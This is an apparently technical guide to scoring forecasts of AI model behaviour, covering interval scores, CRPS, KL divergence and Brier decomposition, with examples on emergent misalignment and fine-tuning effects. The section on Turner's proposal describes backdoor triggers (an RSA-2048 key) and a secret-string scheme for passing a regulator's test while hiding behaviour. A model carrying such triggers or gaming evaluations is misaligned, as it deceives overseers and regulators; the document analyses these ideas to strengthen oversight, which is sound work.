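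The other remedy is to collect the forecaster's whole distribution, grade it with a proper score, and weigh overestimates against underestimates only when making the decision. This is better if several people will use the forecast or if the weights might change. A regulator who later decides that underestimates are nine times as bad as overestimates needs the 90th percentile, which is 72.8% for this developer. The regulator can't calculate that from the reported 68.4% alone, because a developer whose belief was centred on 66% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points would have reported the same figure.

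### Scoring a range

A forecaster can convey uncertainty with a range that should contain the result with a stated probability. An 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The interval score adds its width to a penalty for missing:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the result to the nearer end, if the result falls outside

Here α is the probability left outside the interval, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval, so each point of distance costs 2/0.2 = 10. Lower scores are better. Compare an 80% interval of 50 to 70 with one of 30 to 90:

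| 80% interval | Result of 65 | Result of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 | 20 | 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 |
| 30 to 90 | 60 | 60 |

The narrow interval scores much better if the result is 65 and slightly worse if it is 75. The two intervals tie if the result is 46 or 74.

The score is proper because each end of the interval is a quantile forecast. Raising the upper end by one point adds one point to the score for width and removes ten whenever the result lies above the interval, so raising it improves the expected score until the chance of a higher result falls to 10%. For the developer whose belief is centred on 60% with a standard deviation of 10, the best interval runs from about 47 to 73 and has an expected score of 35.1. The interval from 50 to 70 is a little too narrow, with an expected score of 36.7, and the interval from 30 to 90 has an expected score of 60.1.

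Counting how often the results fall inside the intervals is a useful check for overconfidence, which is common in language models. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions about news events, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, captured 79.1% of the answers. The count is not enough on its own, because a forecaster could reach exactly 80% by answering "0 to 100" on eight questions out of ten and giving absurd ranges on the other two. In *QuantSightBench*, GPT-5.1 captured slightly fewer answers than GPT-5.4 (74.6% against 75.3%) but had a clearly better interval score, calculated on logarithms so that questions with huge answers would not dominate.

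A judge or user can correct overconfidence if the forecaster has a track record. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small models for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained 63% of the true answers and its 99% intervals contained 64%, so asking for more certainty hardly improved coverage. They then measured how far the true answers to earlier questions had fallen outside each model's intervals, and widened its new intervals by a matching margin. Across the models, the 99% intervals then contained about 99% of the answers, up from 65%, and the interval score fell by 54%. The correction relies on new questions resembling the old ones, so a margin learned from ordinary fine-tuning runs could be much too small for a dataset with an unusual side effect.

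### Scoring the whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades a full distribution by turning it into many yes/no forecasts. For every threshold t, the distribution implies a probability F(t) that the result will be t or lower. The judge calculates the Brier score of each of these forecasts and adds them up over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt

The term 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if the result y was at or below the threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster considers accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% equally likely, and the result is 65%.

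| Thresholds | Probability of a result at or below | Was it? | Brier score | Points covered | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | 1/3 | No | 0.111 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 60 to 65 | 2/3 | No | 0.444 | 5 | 2.22 |
| 65 to 70 | 2/3 | Yes | 0.111 | 5 | 0.56 |

Thresholds below 50 and above 70 add nothing to the score, because the forecaster was certain about them and right. The total is 3.89 points. The judge can also calculate this total from the guesses themselves. The average distance between the forecaster's guesses and the result is 8.33, and half the average distance between two guesses drawn at random is 4.44. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 3.89. This method is convenient when the forecaster is a language model that can be sampled many times.

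Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the CRPS is strictly proper for any distribution with a finite mean, which covers every accuracy and rate. It is measured in the same units as the result, and for a forecaster who puts all the probability on one number it equals the absolute error. A judge can therefore compare single-number forecasts with full distributions. The following forecasts are all centred on 60%:

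| Forecast | CRPS if the result is 65 | CRPS if the result is 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Standard deviation 5 | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| Standard deviation 10 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Standard deviation 20 | 5.2 | 9.0 |

By this measure, GPT-5's average error of 14.8 on EVALCAST is its CRPS if every guess is treated as certain. If its errors followed a bell curve, giving the same guesses with the right amount of uncertainty would have cut the score to about 10.5. A fair measure of skill would then need a baseline that also includes uncertainty. *OpenEstimate* (2025) does this by dividing a language model's CRPS by that of a statistical estimate made from a small sample of real data.

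The log score also works for distributions, but it gives no credit for probability placed near the actual result. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) compares two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190. The first was centred on 60 with a wide spread, and the second was centred on 80 with a narrower spread. The first got the better log score, because its long tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second did better on a close relative of the CRPS, because more of its probability lay near 190. For a predicted accuracy, the CRPS is usually better, since a forecaster who expected 69% deserves credit when the result is 70%. The log score is more suitable if badly misjudging a single result would do serious harm.

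Few people can draw a whole distribution, so a judge can ask for a median and several intervals instead. Bracher and colleagues multiply each interval's score by α/2 and the median's absolute error by one half, then average the results. In their example, three intervals and a median were enough to approximate the CRPS well.

A regulator may care mainly about high results, such as a deception rate above 10%. The judge can reflect this by scoring every case and giving more weight to the CRPS thresholds above 10%, which keeps the score proper. If the judge scored only the cases in which the rate turned out to be above 10%, a forecaster who saw a 30% chance of a 41% rate and a 70% chance of a harmless one would report 41% with certainty, because the harmless cases would never be scored. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes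 the same problem for a weather agency that scores only hours of heavy rain.

### The floor set by the size of the test

Even someone who knew a model's true accuracy could not predict its test score exactly, because the score depends on which questions the test includes. If the true accuracy is 70% and the test has 200 independent questions, the standard error of the score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. A forecaster who knew the true accuracy would still have an average absolute error of about 2.6 points and an average CRPS of about 1.8 points. Their 80% interval should run from about 66% to 74%.

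The 3.2-point floor makes good forecasters look more alike than they are. If a forecaster's estimates of the true accuracy are typically off by 5 points, their typical error on the test score is √(5² + 3.2²) = 5.9 points, less than twice that of a forecaster who knows the true accuracy. Halving the floor takes four times as many questions.

Extra questions help much less if they are variations on the same few problems. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests mathematics with 100 problem templates, each filled in with 20 different sets of details. A score near 70% has a standard error of 2.29 points, compared with about 1 point if the 2,000 questions were independent. Adding more versions of each template could reduce this error by at most another 3.4%, while halving it would take about 400 templates. Forecasters therefore need to know how many distinct problems a test contains to choose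 a sensible range, and they should widen it further if training the model again could change the result.

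## Scoring a predicted distribution of outputs, and whether a good score shows understanding

A language model can answer the same question in many ways, and a full forecast gives a probability for each. Suppose a user asks the model trained on faulty car-maintenance answers whether it is safe to drive with squealing brakes. The model answers honestly 70% of the time, makes an innocent mistake 20% of the time and deceives the user 10% of the time. A forecaster predicted 80%, 15% and 5%. To grade this forecast, a judge has to measure the distance between the two distributions.

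### KL divergence

Under the log score, the forecaster loses log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits if the model answers honestly, 2.74 bits if it makes a mistake and 4.32 bits if it deceives. Weighted by how often each happens, the expected loss is 1.205 bits. A forecaster who knew the exact probabilities would still lose 1.157 bits on average, because nobody can know which answer the model will give next. The shortfall of 0.048 bits is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

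KL divergence = Σ q(x) × log₂(q(x) / p(x))

Here q(x) is the model's true probability of giving answer x, and p(x) is the forecast. The KL divergence is zero if the forecast matches the model exactly and positive otherwise, which means the log score is strictly proper. The expected log loss is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the true distribution, which is the 1.157 bits that no forecaster can avoid. For the Brier score, the avoidable part is the sum over x of (p(x) − q(x))², which is 0.015 in this example. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) split both scores this way in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*.

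Entropy varies a lot between prompts. A model has few likely continuations for "The capital of France is", but thousands for the opening of a story. Subtracting the entropy lets a judge compare forecasts on the two prompts without penalising the forecaster who was given the story.

The KL divergence penalises omissions much more than needless caution. It is infinite if a forecaster gives 0% to something the model sometimes does, but only 0.074 bits if they give 5% to something the model never does and divide the other 95% in the right proportions.

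Small errors also add up over a long answer. The KL divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. If the divergence averages 0.05 bits per token, the total over 200 tokens is 10 bits, so the forecast typically gives the model's actual answer about a thousandth of the probability that the model gave it.

### When there are only samples

A judge who can read a model's probabilities can calculate the KL divergence exactly, so the score does not depend on which answers happen to be sampled. But developers do not always reveal those probabilities, and nobody can list every answer a model might write, so the judge may have only a sample of the model's answers.

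If the forecaster states probabilities, the judge can average the log loss over the samples. This estimates the expected log loss, which is the KL divergence plus the unknown entropy of the model's output distribution. The entropy is the same for everyone forecasting the same question, so the difference between two forecasters' average losses estimates the difference between their KL divergences.

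Scoring is harder if the forecaster can also supply only samples, as when a language model writes out predictions of another model's answers. The judge could estimate the forecast probabilities by counting, but an answer with a forecast probability of 1% will be missing from 100 samples about 37% of the time. If the other model gives that missing answer, the estimated log loss is infinite.

Shao and colleagues show that the Brier score can be estimated with only two samples from the forecaster. They write it as 2P(y) − ΣP(x)², where P is the forecast and y is the model's actual answer. This is 1 minus the Brier loss for several outcomes, so higher is better. The estimate from two guesses, x₁ and x₂, is

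1{x₁ = y} + 1{x₂ = y} − 1{x₁ = x₂}

where each term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The forecaster gets 1 point if at least one guess matches the model's answer, −1 if the guesses match each other but not the model, and 0 if all three answers differ. Suppose the model answers the brake question honestly. Two guesses from the 80/15/5 forecast include at least one "honest" 96% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 2.5% of the time. The average is 0.96 − 0.025 = 0.935, exactly the score that the formula gives.

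The second guess makes the estimate proper. If the judge took one guess and gave a point for a match, a forecaster who always guessed "honest" would match the model 70% of the time, while one who guessed in the true proportions of 70/20/10 would match it only 54%. With two guesses, the first forecaster averages 0.40 and the second 0.54.

Shao and colleagues needed this method because their language model produces several tokens at once and has no explicit probabilities. They tested it on ordinary models by scoring runs of one to four tokens, and the combined score correlated at −0.966 with the usual log loss. A single estimate is very coarse, so a judge has to average many.

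Exact matching doesn't work for full answers, since two honest replies about brakes will almost never use the same words. The judge can sort the answers into categories and match those instead, or use the energy score, which replaces matches with distances and extends the CRPS from single numbers to vectors, such as numerical representations of text. Either way, the score reflects only the differences that the categories or distances capture.

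### Turner's test of next-token predictions

In *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, Turner proposed grading developers on how well they forecast a model's next-token probabilities. Their average error, measured in log-probabilities, would have to stay within a fixed tolerance, but he didn't propose a figure for the tolerance.

Turner thought the judge might grade only the most likely tokens. In his opening example, the developer gives the top two words probabilities of 4% and 1.5%. Grading only those two would ignore 94.5% of the distribution, including any unusual continuation that might reveal a problem. The KL divergence covers every token, but averaging it over prompts can hide a large error on one of them. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 bits and there are 200 prompts. A developer could predict 199 of them perfectly and, on the last, give a probability of 1 in 1,000 to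 a word that the model is certain to write. The error on that prompt is about 10 bits, but the average over all 200 is just under 0.05, which is within the tolerance. Turner suggested giving more weight to important prompts, such as those that try to turn the model into an autonomous agent.

The test would be extremely hard to pass. Turner thought developers probably couldn't pass it without serious effort, even for a model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. He considered starting with a looser tolerance and tightening it over time. He rejected a version in which developers would predict only which algorithm a model would write for a coding task, because it seemed far too easy.

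Turner argued that the test would force developers to work out what the network was computing, because it required precise predictions over many different prompts. Developers might make rough predictions from statistics about text, but to get the error below some level they would need to understand the model itself. At first he presented passing the test as enough to justify releasing a model.

### Predicting without understanding

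The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger disagreed. He thought a developer could predict test results well without the kind of understanding that matters for safety.

Hubinger's broadest objection was that he saw no clear reason why skill at predicting other behaviour would carry over to the important cases, such as a model turning against its developers, which nobody can safely test in advance. A model might, for instance, misbehave only when shown the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. A tester who doesn't know the factors can't write that prompt. Turner doubted that training would produce such a trigger, and argued that the models his test would miss might not be realistic. Hubinger replied that a guess without strong evidence can't justify treating the test as sufficient. Turner agreed and withdrew his claim that the test was sufficient, but still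 supported using it as one of several.

Hubinger was right, and his argument doesn't depend on exotic triggers. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a deceptive answer on every prompt, and the developer puts the chance at 1 in a million. If the rest of the forecast is right, the error is only 0.0085 bits. With a tolerance of 0.05 bits, the developer would easily pass despite underestimating the chance of deception a thousandfold.

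Hubinger's second objection was that the best way to predict a language model might be to study web pages. He imagined an AI so good at imitating web text that a forecaster could treat it as a perfect imitator and ignore how it worked. Turner answered that real models don't match web text exactly, and that their precise probabilities probably reveal something about their internal structure. He was unsure how much, and accepted that 200 prompts might not be enough to identify that structure.

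This reply works only if the tolerance is smaller than the error of a forecaster who knows only text statistics, and Turner didn't know how small that would be. His second proposal was a better answer. It would make developers predict what happens after someone edits the model's internal workings, for example by switching off part of the network or copying in activations from another prompt. Web pages contain no statistics about the effects of such edits. The edited model still might not show how the original would behave in an untested situation, so the proposal answers the second objection but not the first.

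A developer could also train a similar model and see what it does. Hubinger pointed out that this would produce good predictions with no additional understanding, and evidence from fine-tuning supports him. Chen and colleagues used three leading models as forecasters and showed them what had happened when weaker models were trained on the same dataset. The chance that a forecaster ranked a case with the failure above one without it rose from 57–64% to 72–76%, although the forecasters had learned nothing new about the target model's internals.

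Turner replied that his ban on unpredictable helper AIs seemed to rule out using a similar model. One commenter suggested getting round the ban with very simple helpers. A developer can predict a matrix multiplication by memorising the weights, and a language model is largely a chain of such steps, so a developer with enough approved helpers could run the whole model. Turner had suggested also requiring developers to predict the combined system's output, which would close the loophole in principle, but a regulator would still have to find out what the developer had run in private.

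Whether this matters depends on what the forecast is for. If a developer wants to know whether a dataset is safe to train on, a similar model's result is useful evidence even if nobody understands it. That result is much less useful if the score is meant to show that the developer's judgement can be trusted in situations where no model has been tested.

### Gaming the test

Commenters also looked for ways to pass without trying to understand the model. The commenter who had suggested simple helpers had the most serious idea, which was to train the model to give very simple answers unless a prompt begins with a secret string. The regulator doesn't have the string, so it sees only the simple answers, which the developer can predict. The commenter compared this to Volkswagen, whose cars reduced their emissions during official tests. Turner was rightly concerned, because even a tolerance of zero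 wouldn't stop it. A regulator could check that the model is as capable during the test as in use, and could draw some prompts from real conversations after release.

Another suggestion was to change the model just enough to pass the test. During training, the developer would push it towards simple statistics about which word tends to follow which, then forecast its outputs from a table of those statistics. A simple, well-understood model could replace the table. This training would probably make the product worse, which limits how far a developer would go. But the developer would only need to get the model within the test's tolerance, and would still understand only the table. The test is vulnerable to this, and also misses rare dangers, because a model can be close to the forecast on average and very different in the cases that matter.

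The commenter who suggested the secret string also proposed training a model to imitate one person saying whatever comes to mind. Turner objected that the developer would have to predict the probabilities of many words, not just the most likely one. This is a good objection because knowing someone well doesn't tell you whether they will choose a particular word 4% or 1.5% of the time.

The simplest flaw in the proposal is that, read literally, it would let developers release a harmful model if they predicted the harm accurately. A regulator can fix this by also requiring the predicted and actual outputs to be safe.

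Hubinger preferred to test a developer's understanding directly, by asking what kind of model its training had produced and why. He admitted that nobody knew how a developer could prove that it understood this. One candidate was causal scrubbing, which checks whether an explanation of a network's workings accounts for its behaviour, but he thought it would accept the useless explanation that every part of the model matters for everything it does. Prediction tests can at least catch a developer who is confident and wrong.

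Turner eventually dropped the whole proposal because he no longer believed in deceptive alignment. That reason has no bearing on whether accurate predictions show understanding.

### Scoring a predicted rate in bits

A predicted rate of misbehaviour is a distribution with only two outcomes, so a judge can score it with the KL divergence too. *From Data to Behavior* made such forecasts for datasets with a hidden bias. In one case, a language model instructed to love pandas wrote the training answers, and the researchers filtered out anything that seemed related to pandas. Some of the remaining examples were just lists of numbers. Models trained on them still became more likely to name the panda as their favourite animal.

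To forecast the effect, the researchers ran the model, before any fine-tuning, on the training examples and averaged its internal activations at the last token of each. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered the test questions. They used the share of answers that mentioned pandas as their forecast of the share after training. For Qwen3-14B on one A100 chip, this took 449 seconds, while fine-tuning took 2,519 seconds.

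For a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the forecast was 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%. The KL divergence is

0.634 × log₂(0.634/0.232) + 0.366 × log₂(0.366/0.768) = 0.92 − 0.39 = 0.53 bits

A forecaster who knew the true rate would lose 0.95 bits per answer, and this forecast lost 1.48. The researchers emphasise that the forecast correctly predicted a sharp increase, but the rate it predicted was about 40 percentage points too low.

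Their results for Qwen3-14B allow a comparison with someone who predicts that training will change nothing:

| Subject of the hidden bias | Rate before training | Forecast | Rate after training | KL divergence of forecast (bits) | KL divergence of "no change" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | 0.006 | 0.134 |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 2.04 | 3.24 |
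| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | 2.26 | 1.78 |

The method beat "no change" on three of the four subjects, and two of its forecasts were excellent. On New York City it predicted a rise, but the rate collapsed. The average KL divergence across the four subjects was 1.08 bits for the method and 1.30 for "no change". That lead is modest, and the two large misses account for nearly all of both averages.

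The researchers also predicted how often the model would give unsafe answers to attack prompts. Before training, the rate was 40.75%. After training on harmless instructions that did not touch on safety, it rose to 44.85%. The forecast was 52.10%, so a forecast of no change would have been closer. The same was true for instructions that did discuss safety. The method did better on the two coding datasets. For insecure code, it predicted 44.85% and the actual rate was 45.40%.

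### Why a baseline of 0% breaks the log score

*From Data to Behavior* compares its method with a keyword search and with GPT-4o's judgement of the text. Neither found anything suspicious, and the researchers recorded each as a forecast of 0%. If the behaviour appears in some answers but not all, every forecast between 0% and 100% beats these baselines by an infinite margin, so beating them is not evidence of skill.

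A floor on the forecast probabilities makes the margin finite, but the margin then depends on the floor chosen. A forecast of 0% has a KL divergence from the actual rate of 63.4% of 11.7 bits with a floor of one in a million, and 5.4 bits with a floor of one in a thousand.

More importantly, 0% misrepresents what the baselines found. If a keyword search finds no trace of pandas, the sensible forecast is that the model will mention them as often as before, which for Qwen3-14B is 13.4% of the time. The method's own forecasts have the same flaw, because the researchers recorded 0% whenever the predicted change was smaller than a threshold. For the ordinary dataset used for comparison, they therefore list a forecast of 0% for pandas next to an actual rate of 13.4%, and that forecast also gets an infinitely bad log score.

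A judge would also need the researchers to fix the multiple of the average activations before training, because the forecast depends heavily on it. With 32 training examples from the Reagan dataset, a multiple of 1 gives a forecast of 18.8% and 2 gives 21.4%, but 3 gives only 3.2% because the model starts to produce nonsense. The paper's main text describes choosing the "best result" from multiples between 0 and 8, which would not be a forecast if "best" meant closest to the outcome. The appendix describes choosing the largest multiple at which the model still writes coherently. The safety results fit the appendix's description better, since the researchers reported the forecasts for a multiple of 2 although those for 1 were closer to the outcome.

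### Training a model to predict itself

Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried to train models to predict how fine-tuning would change their own answers. Putting examples of the training data in a model's prompt isn't enough to predict these changes, because emergent misalignment appears when a model is trained on bad examples but not when they are only in its prompt.

They took 100 areas of advice, such as careers and personal finance, and wrote slightly harmful answers for each. Half of the areas were for teaching the forecaster and half for testing it. For each pair of areas, they did the following:

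1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful advice from the first area, such as careers.
2. They asked this copy questions from the second area, such as finance, and recorded its answers.
3. They showed the original model some of the career examples and a finance question, and trained it to give the answer that the fine-tuned copy had given.

The 50 teaching areas gave 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs for training. The researchers tested the forecaster on pairs in which one or both areas were new.

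To score the forecast, another language model rated how evil the predicted and actual answers were, from 0 to 100. The researchers then calculated the root-mean-square error across all pairs of areas, and the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. The two measures can disagree. If the actual ratings are 40, 50 and 60 and the forecasts are 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect but every forecast is 30 points too low. A high correlation is enough for choosing the least harmful of several datasets, but a developer deciding whether a dataset is safe enough to use needs a small error.

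One baseline used the fine-tuned models' real results but shuffled them among the training areas. This kept information about how evil answers about finance tended to be, but not about how that depended on the training data. A second baseline used only the typical effect of each training area.

The forecaster with 4 billion parameters had a lower error than every baseline on all three groups of new pairs. The one with 0.5 billion had a higher error than both shuffled baselines, mainly because its ratings were spread differently from the real ones. Measured by correlation, which ignores some of that mismatch, it did better than the second baseline but worse than the first. This was a weak test, however, because there was little to predict. The first baseline was almost perfect for the small model, which means the choice of training data made hardly any difference.

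Both measures use average ratings, so they can miss important differences between distributions. A model that always gives mildly bad advice could have the same average as one that gives excellent advice half the time and terrible advice the other half.

The researchers recognised that the 4-billion-parameter model's success wasn't very surprising, because anyone who has seen a few cases of emergent misalignment could guess that bad career advice will lead to bad financial advice. So they tried unrelated preferences, such as how someone apologises and how many books they read. A 14-billion-parameter model predicted these fairly well, but many of the links were still guessable. For example, a model trained to want to be an artist said it handled stress with creative activities.

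They then looked for effects that people would not foresee, using historical figures, broad personas and nine published cases of strange generalisation, among other ideas. They could not reproduce any truly surprising behaviour in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and suspected that the models were too small. The experiment leaves open whether a model can learn to predict surprising generalisation. It also wouldn't satisfy Hubinger, because the forecaster, much like a similar model, gives an answer without explaining it.

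### Good rankings with poor probabilities

Without special training, models seem to be bad at predicting their own behaviour. When Chen and colleagues asked target models to forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning, the models ranked cases slightly worse than chance. But the target models were weaker than the other forecasters, so this may reflect poor general forecasting ability rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

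Chen and colleagues tested forecasters on 426 combinations of model, dataset and failure, and the failure appeared in 95 of them. The models and datasets were all new to the trained forecasters. The researchers report the Brier score, ranking, and accuracy on a version of the test in which half of the answers are "yes", so always answering "no" scores only 50%.

Leading language models did poorly when shown the data and asked for a probability. All 17 had ranking scores between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the task. In their system, one language model searches the dataset for harmful patterns, and another rates how strongly these patterns push the target model towards each failure. A simple statistical formula, fitted to earlier results, combines two of these ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the target model already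 shows it.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Ranking (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The same 24.6% for every question | 0.174 | 0.500 |
| Each failure's usual frequency | 0.153 | 0.713 |
| Inkling, an open model trained on earlier outcomes | 0.165 | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the system's four inputs | 0.206 | 0.785 |
| The full system | 0.134 | 0.801 |

The forecast in the first row is calculated from how often failures occurred in the training questions. The full system's Brier loss was 23% lower than that forecast's. With the same inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well as the full system, but its probabilities were so far off that its Brier score was worse than that of a constant 24.6% forecast. A judge who looked only at ranking would have missed this. The prompt didn't allow forecasts of 0% or 100%, so Chen and colleagues could also have used the log score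 without a floor.

A forecaster can get a high ranking score by knowing only which failures are common. The forecaster in the table's second row never looks at the data, yet it scores 0.713, higher than any language model prompted directly. It gives every dataset the same probability for a given failure, so it scores exactly 0.5 when the judge compares datasets one failure at a time, while the full system scores 0.79. This comparison is more relevant to a developer choosing between datasets.

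The yes/no outcome also leaves out the size of the effect. Among the datasets that weren't meant to be harmless, 15% of the failures counted as having appeared rose by less than one percentage point. A forecaster gets the same credit for predicting one of these as for predicting a jump from 10% to 60%.

The full system succeeds mostly by judging datasets. Only one of its four inputs depends on the target model, and that input adds little. Chen and colleagues describe the system as an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model being trained. Such a system is useful for screening data, but a developer could score well with it while knowing very little about how its own model differs from others.

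## Calibration and resolution: what each part of a score measures

In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol could tell risky datasets from safe ones but gave poor probabilities. The Brier score splits exactly into parts, so a judge can measure these two abilities separately.

### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose a judge has the results for 100 fine-tuning datasets, 20 of which made the trained model deceive users more often. Three forecasters had made predictions about these results.

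- The constant forecaster said 20% for every dataset.
- The informed forecaster said 70% for 20 datasets, of which 14 caused deception, and 7.5% for the other 80, of which 6 did.
- The overconfident forecaster divided the datasets in the same way, but said 90% for the 20 and 0% for the 80.

To split their scores, the judge puts all the questions that received the same forecast into one group. Let p be the forecast for a group, o the share of the group in which deception appeared, and b the share across all 100 datasets. The average Brier score within a group is

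o(1 − p)² + (1 − o)p² = (p − o)² + o(1 − o)

This algebra is the same as in the proof that the Brier score is proper, except that the observed frequency o replaces the forecaster's belief. The first term is zero if the forecast matches the frequency. The second term remains even then, because the forecaster has not told apart the different outcomes within the group. For example, if 70% of the datasets in a group cause deception, the other 30% do not, but all of them get the same forecast.

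The judge then averages over the groups, counting each by its number of questions. The group frequencies average to b, so

average of o(1 − o) = b(1 − b) − average of (o − b)²

Putting the two steps together gives

Brier score = average of (p − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b)

or miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives the split in the same two steps. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published it in 1973, and forecasters usually call it Murphy's decomposition.

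| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Informed | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.16 | 0.0975 |
| Overconfident | 0.0125 | 0.0625 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Uncertainty depends only on how common the behaviour is, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Forecasters can lower their scores only by reducing miscalibration or increasing resolution.

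The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't say which datasets to avoid. The overconfident forecaster is miscalibrated on both groups, since deception appeared in 70% of the datasets given 90% and in 7.5% of those given 0%, but still has the better score. A developer who chose advisers by calibration alone would prefer the constant forecaster.

Miscalibration is also easier to correct than poor resolution. If events this forecaster gave 90% on earlier questions happened about 70% of the time, and those given 0% happened about 7.5% of the time, a judge can replace the numbers and recover the informed forecaster's score. No such replacement can help the constant forecaster. The judge must fit the correction on earlier questions, because fitting it on the questions being scored would use their answers.

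For GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure appeared in 95 of Chen and colleagues' 426 test cases, so uncertainty was 0.173. The model's Brier score was 0.206, which means its miscalibration exceeded its resolution by 0.033. Chen and colleagues' full system scored 0.134, so its resolution exceeded its miscalibration by 0.039.

The split also works for scores other than the Brier score. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) proves a version for every Bregman divergence, a family of losses that includes squared error and the KL divergence, so a judge can also split the log score or the squared error of a predicted accuracy. The overconfident forecaster does much worse under the log score, where their loss is infinite because they gave 0% to six datasets that caused deception. With a floor of 1%, their loss is 0.63 bits, compared with 0.72 for the constant forecaster and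 0.48 for the informed one.

### Resolution without direction, and sharpness

Resolution measures how much outcomes differ between the groups, not whether the forecaster knew which group was which. If the informed forecaster had swapped the two numbers, saying 7.5% for the risky datasets and 70% for the others, resolution would still be 0.0625, but miscalibration would rise to 0.391 and the Brier score to 0.488. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time has the highest possible resolution and a miscalibration of 1. That forecaster would be very useful to anyone who knew to reverse the answers. A judge who reports resolution should therefore report miscalibration or ranking too.

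Sharpness is how far the forecasts spread out from their average, regardless of the outcomes. Measured by variance, the informed forecaster's sharpness is 0.0625 and the overconfident forecaster's is 0.130. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, sharpness equals resolution, because the forecasts match the observed frequencies. The overconfident forecaster is about twice as sharp as the informed one but has no more resolution, because its forecasts are more extreme than the observed frequencies. Anyone can be sharp by saying 0% or 100%, so sharpness deserves credit only if the forecasts are calibrated. Some papers, including *An intuitive rearranging*, instead use "sharpness" to mean the average of o(1 − o). By that definition both forecasters score 0.0975, and lower is better.

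### How to group the forecasts

Real forecasters rarely repeat the same few numbers, so the judge has to group similar forecasts. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, sorts each agent's 350 forecasts into ten equal ranges and compares the average forecast in each range with the observed frequency. The parts then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because forecasts of 61% and 69% are treated as the same. In *Foresight Arena*, the difference between the sum of the parts and the Brier score was at most about 0.002.

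Groups that are too small cause a worse problem. If a forecaster adds meaningless decimals so that no two forecasts are equal, every question forms its own group. Each group's observed frequency is then 0 or 1, so the forecaster appears to have perfect resolution. Small groups also make calibrated forecasters look miscalibrated. If the true rates for the informed forecaster's two groups were exactly 70% and 7.5%, chance alone would produce an average miscalibration of about 0.003 over repeated sets of 100 datasets. With ten groups instead of two, it would usually be several times larger.

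Splitting the score can change how we interpret a result. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave 2025 versions of Claude and other language models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without web access. For a Claude Opus model, they split the score separately for older questions, whose answers the model might have memorised, and for newer ones.

| | Outcome known by the end of 2024 | Outcome known from 30 June 2025 |
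|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The model's Brier score was better on the newer questions because it was better calibrated on them and because their outcomes were less evenly divided between yes and no. It was worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, although the 95% intervals for the two resolution figures overlap slightly. Its lead over a forecaster who always gave the overall frequency fell from 0.026 to 0.022, so the better score is not good evidence that the model predicts better than it remembers. Perfect calibration on the newer questions would have improved the score only to 0.181, so most of the room for improvement was in resolution.

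### Why outcomes can't define the groups

Checking calibration by grouping forecasts according to what happened can be misleading. The informed forecaster's average forecast was only 51% for the 20 datasets that caused deception and 12% for the 80 that did not. A critic could complain that the forecaster was too timid and should have moved the first group's forecasts towards 100% and the second group's towards 0%.

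The complaint is wrong, because deception appeared in exactly 70% of the datasets given 70% and 7.5% of those given 7.5%. Once the critic sorts datasets by outcome, the only correct forecasts are 100% and 0%, which would require a forecaster to know the answers already. Even the overconfident forecaster seems too cautious by this test, with average forecasts of 63% and 7% in the two groups. A judge who followed the critic's advice would encourage forecasters to exaggerate. A judge who scores only the outcomes that turned out to be surprising makes the same error.

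For any calibrated forecaster, the gap between the two averages equals resolution divided by uncertainty. For the informed forecaster, the gap is 51.25 − 12.19 = 39 percentage points, and resolution divided by uncertainty is 0.0625/0.16 = 0.39. The gap reaches 100 points only if the forecaster can predict every outcome, so a smaller gap shows limited knowledge and is not by itself evidence for or against calibration.

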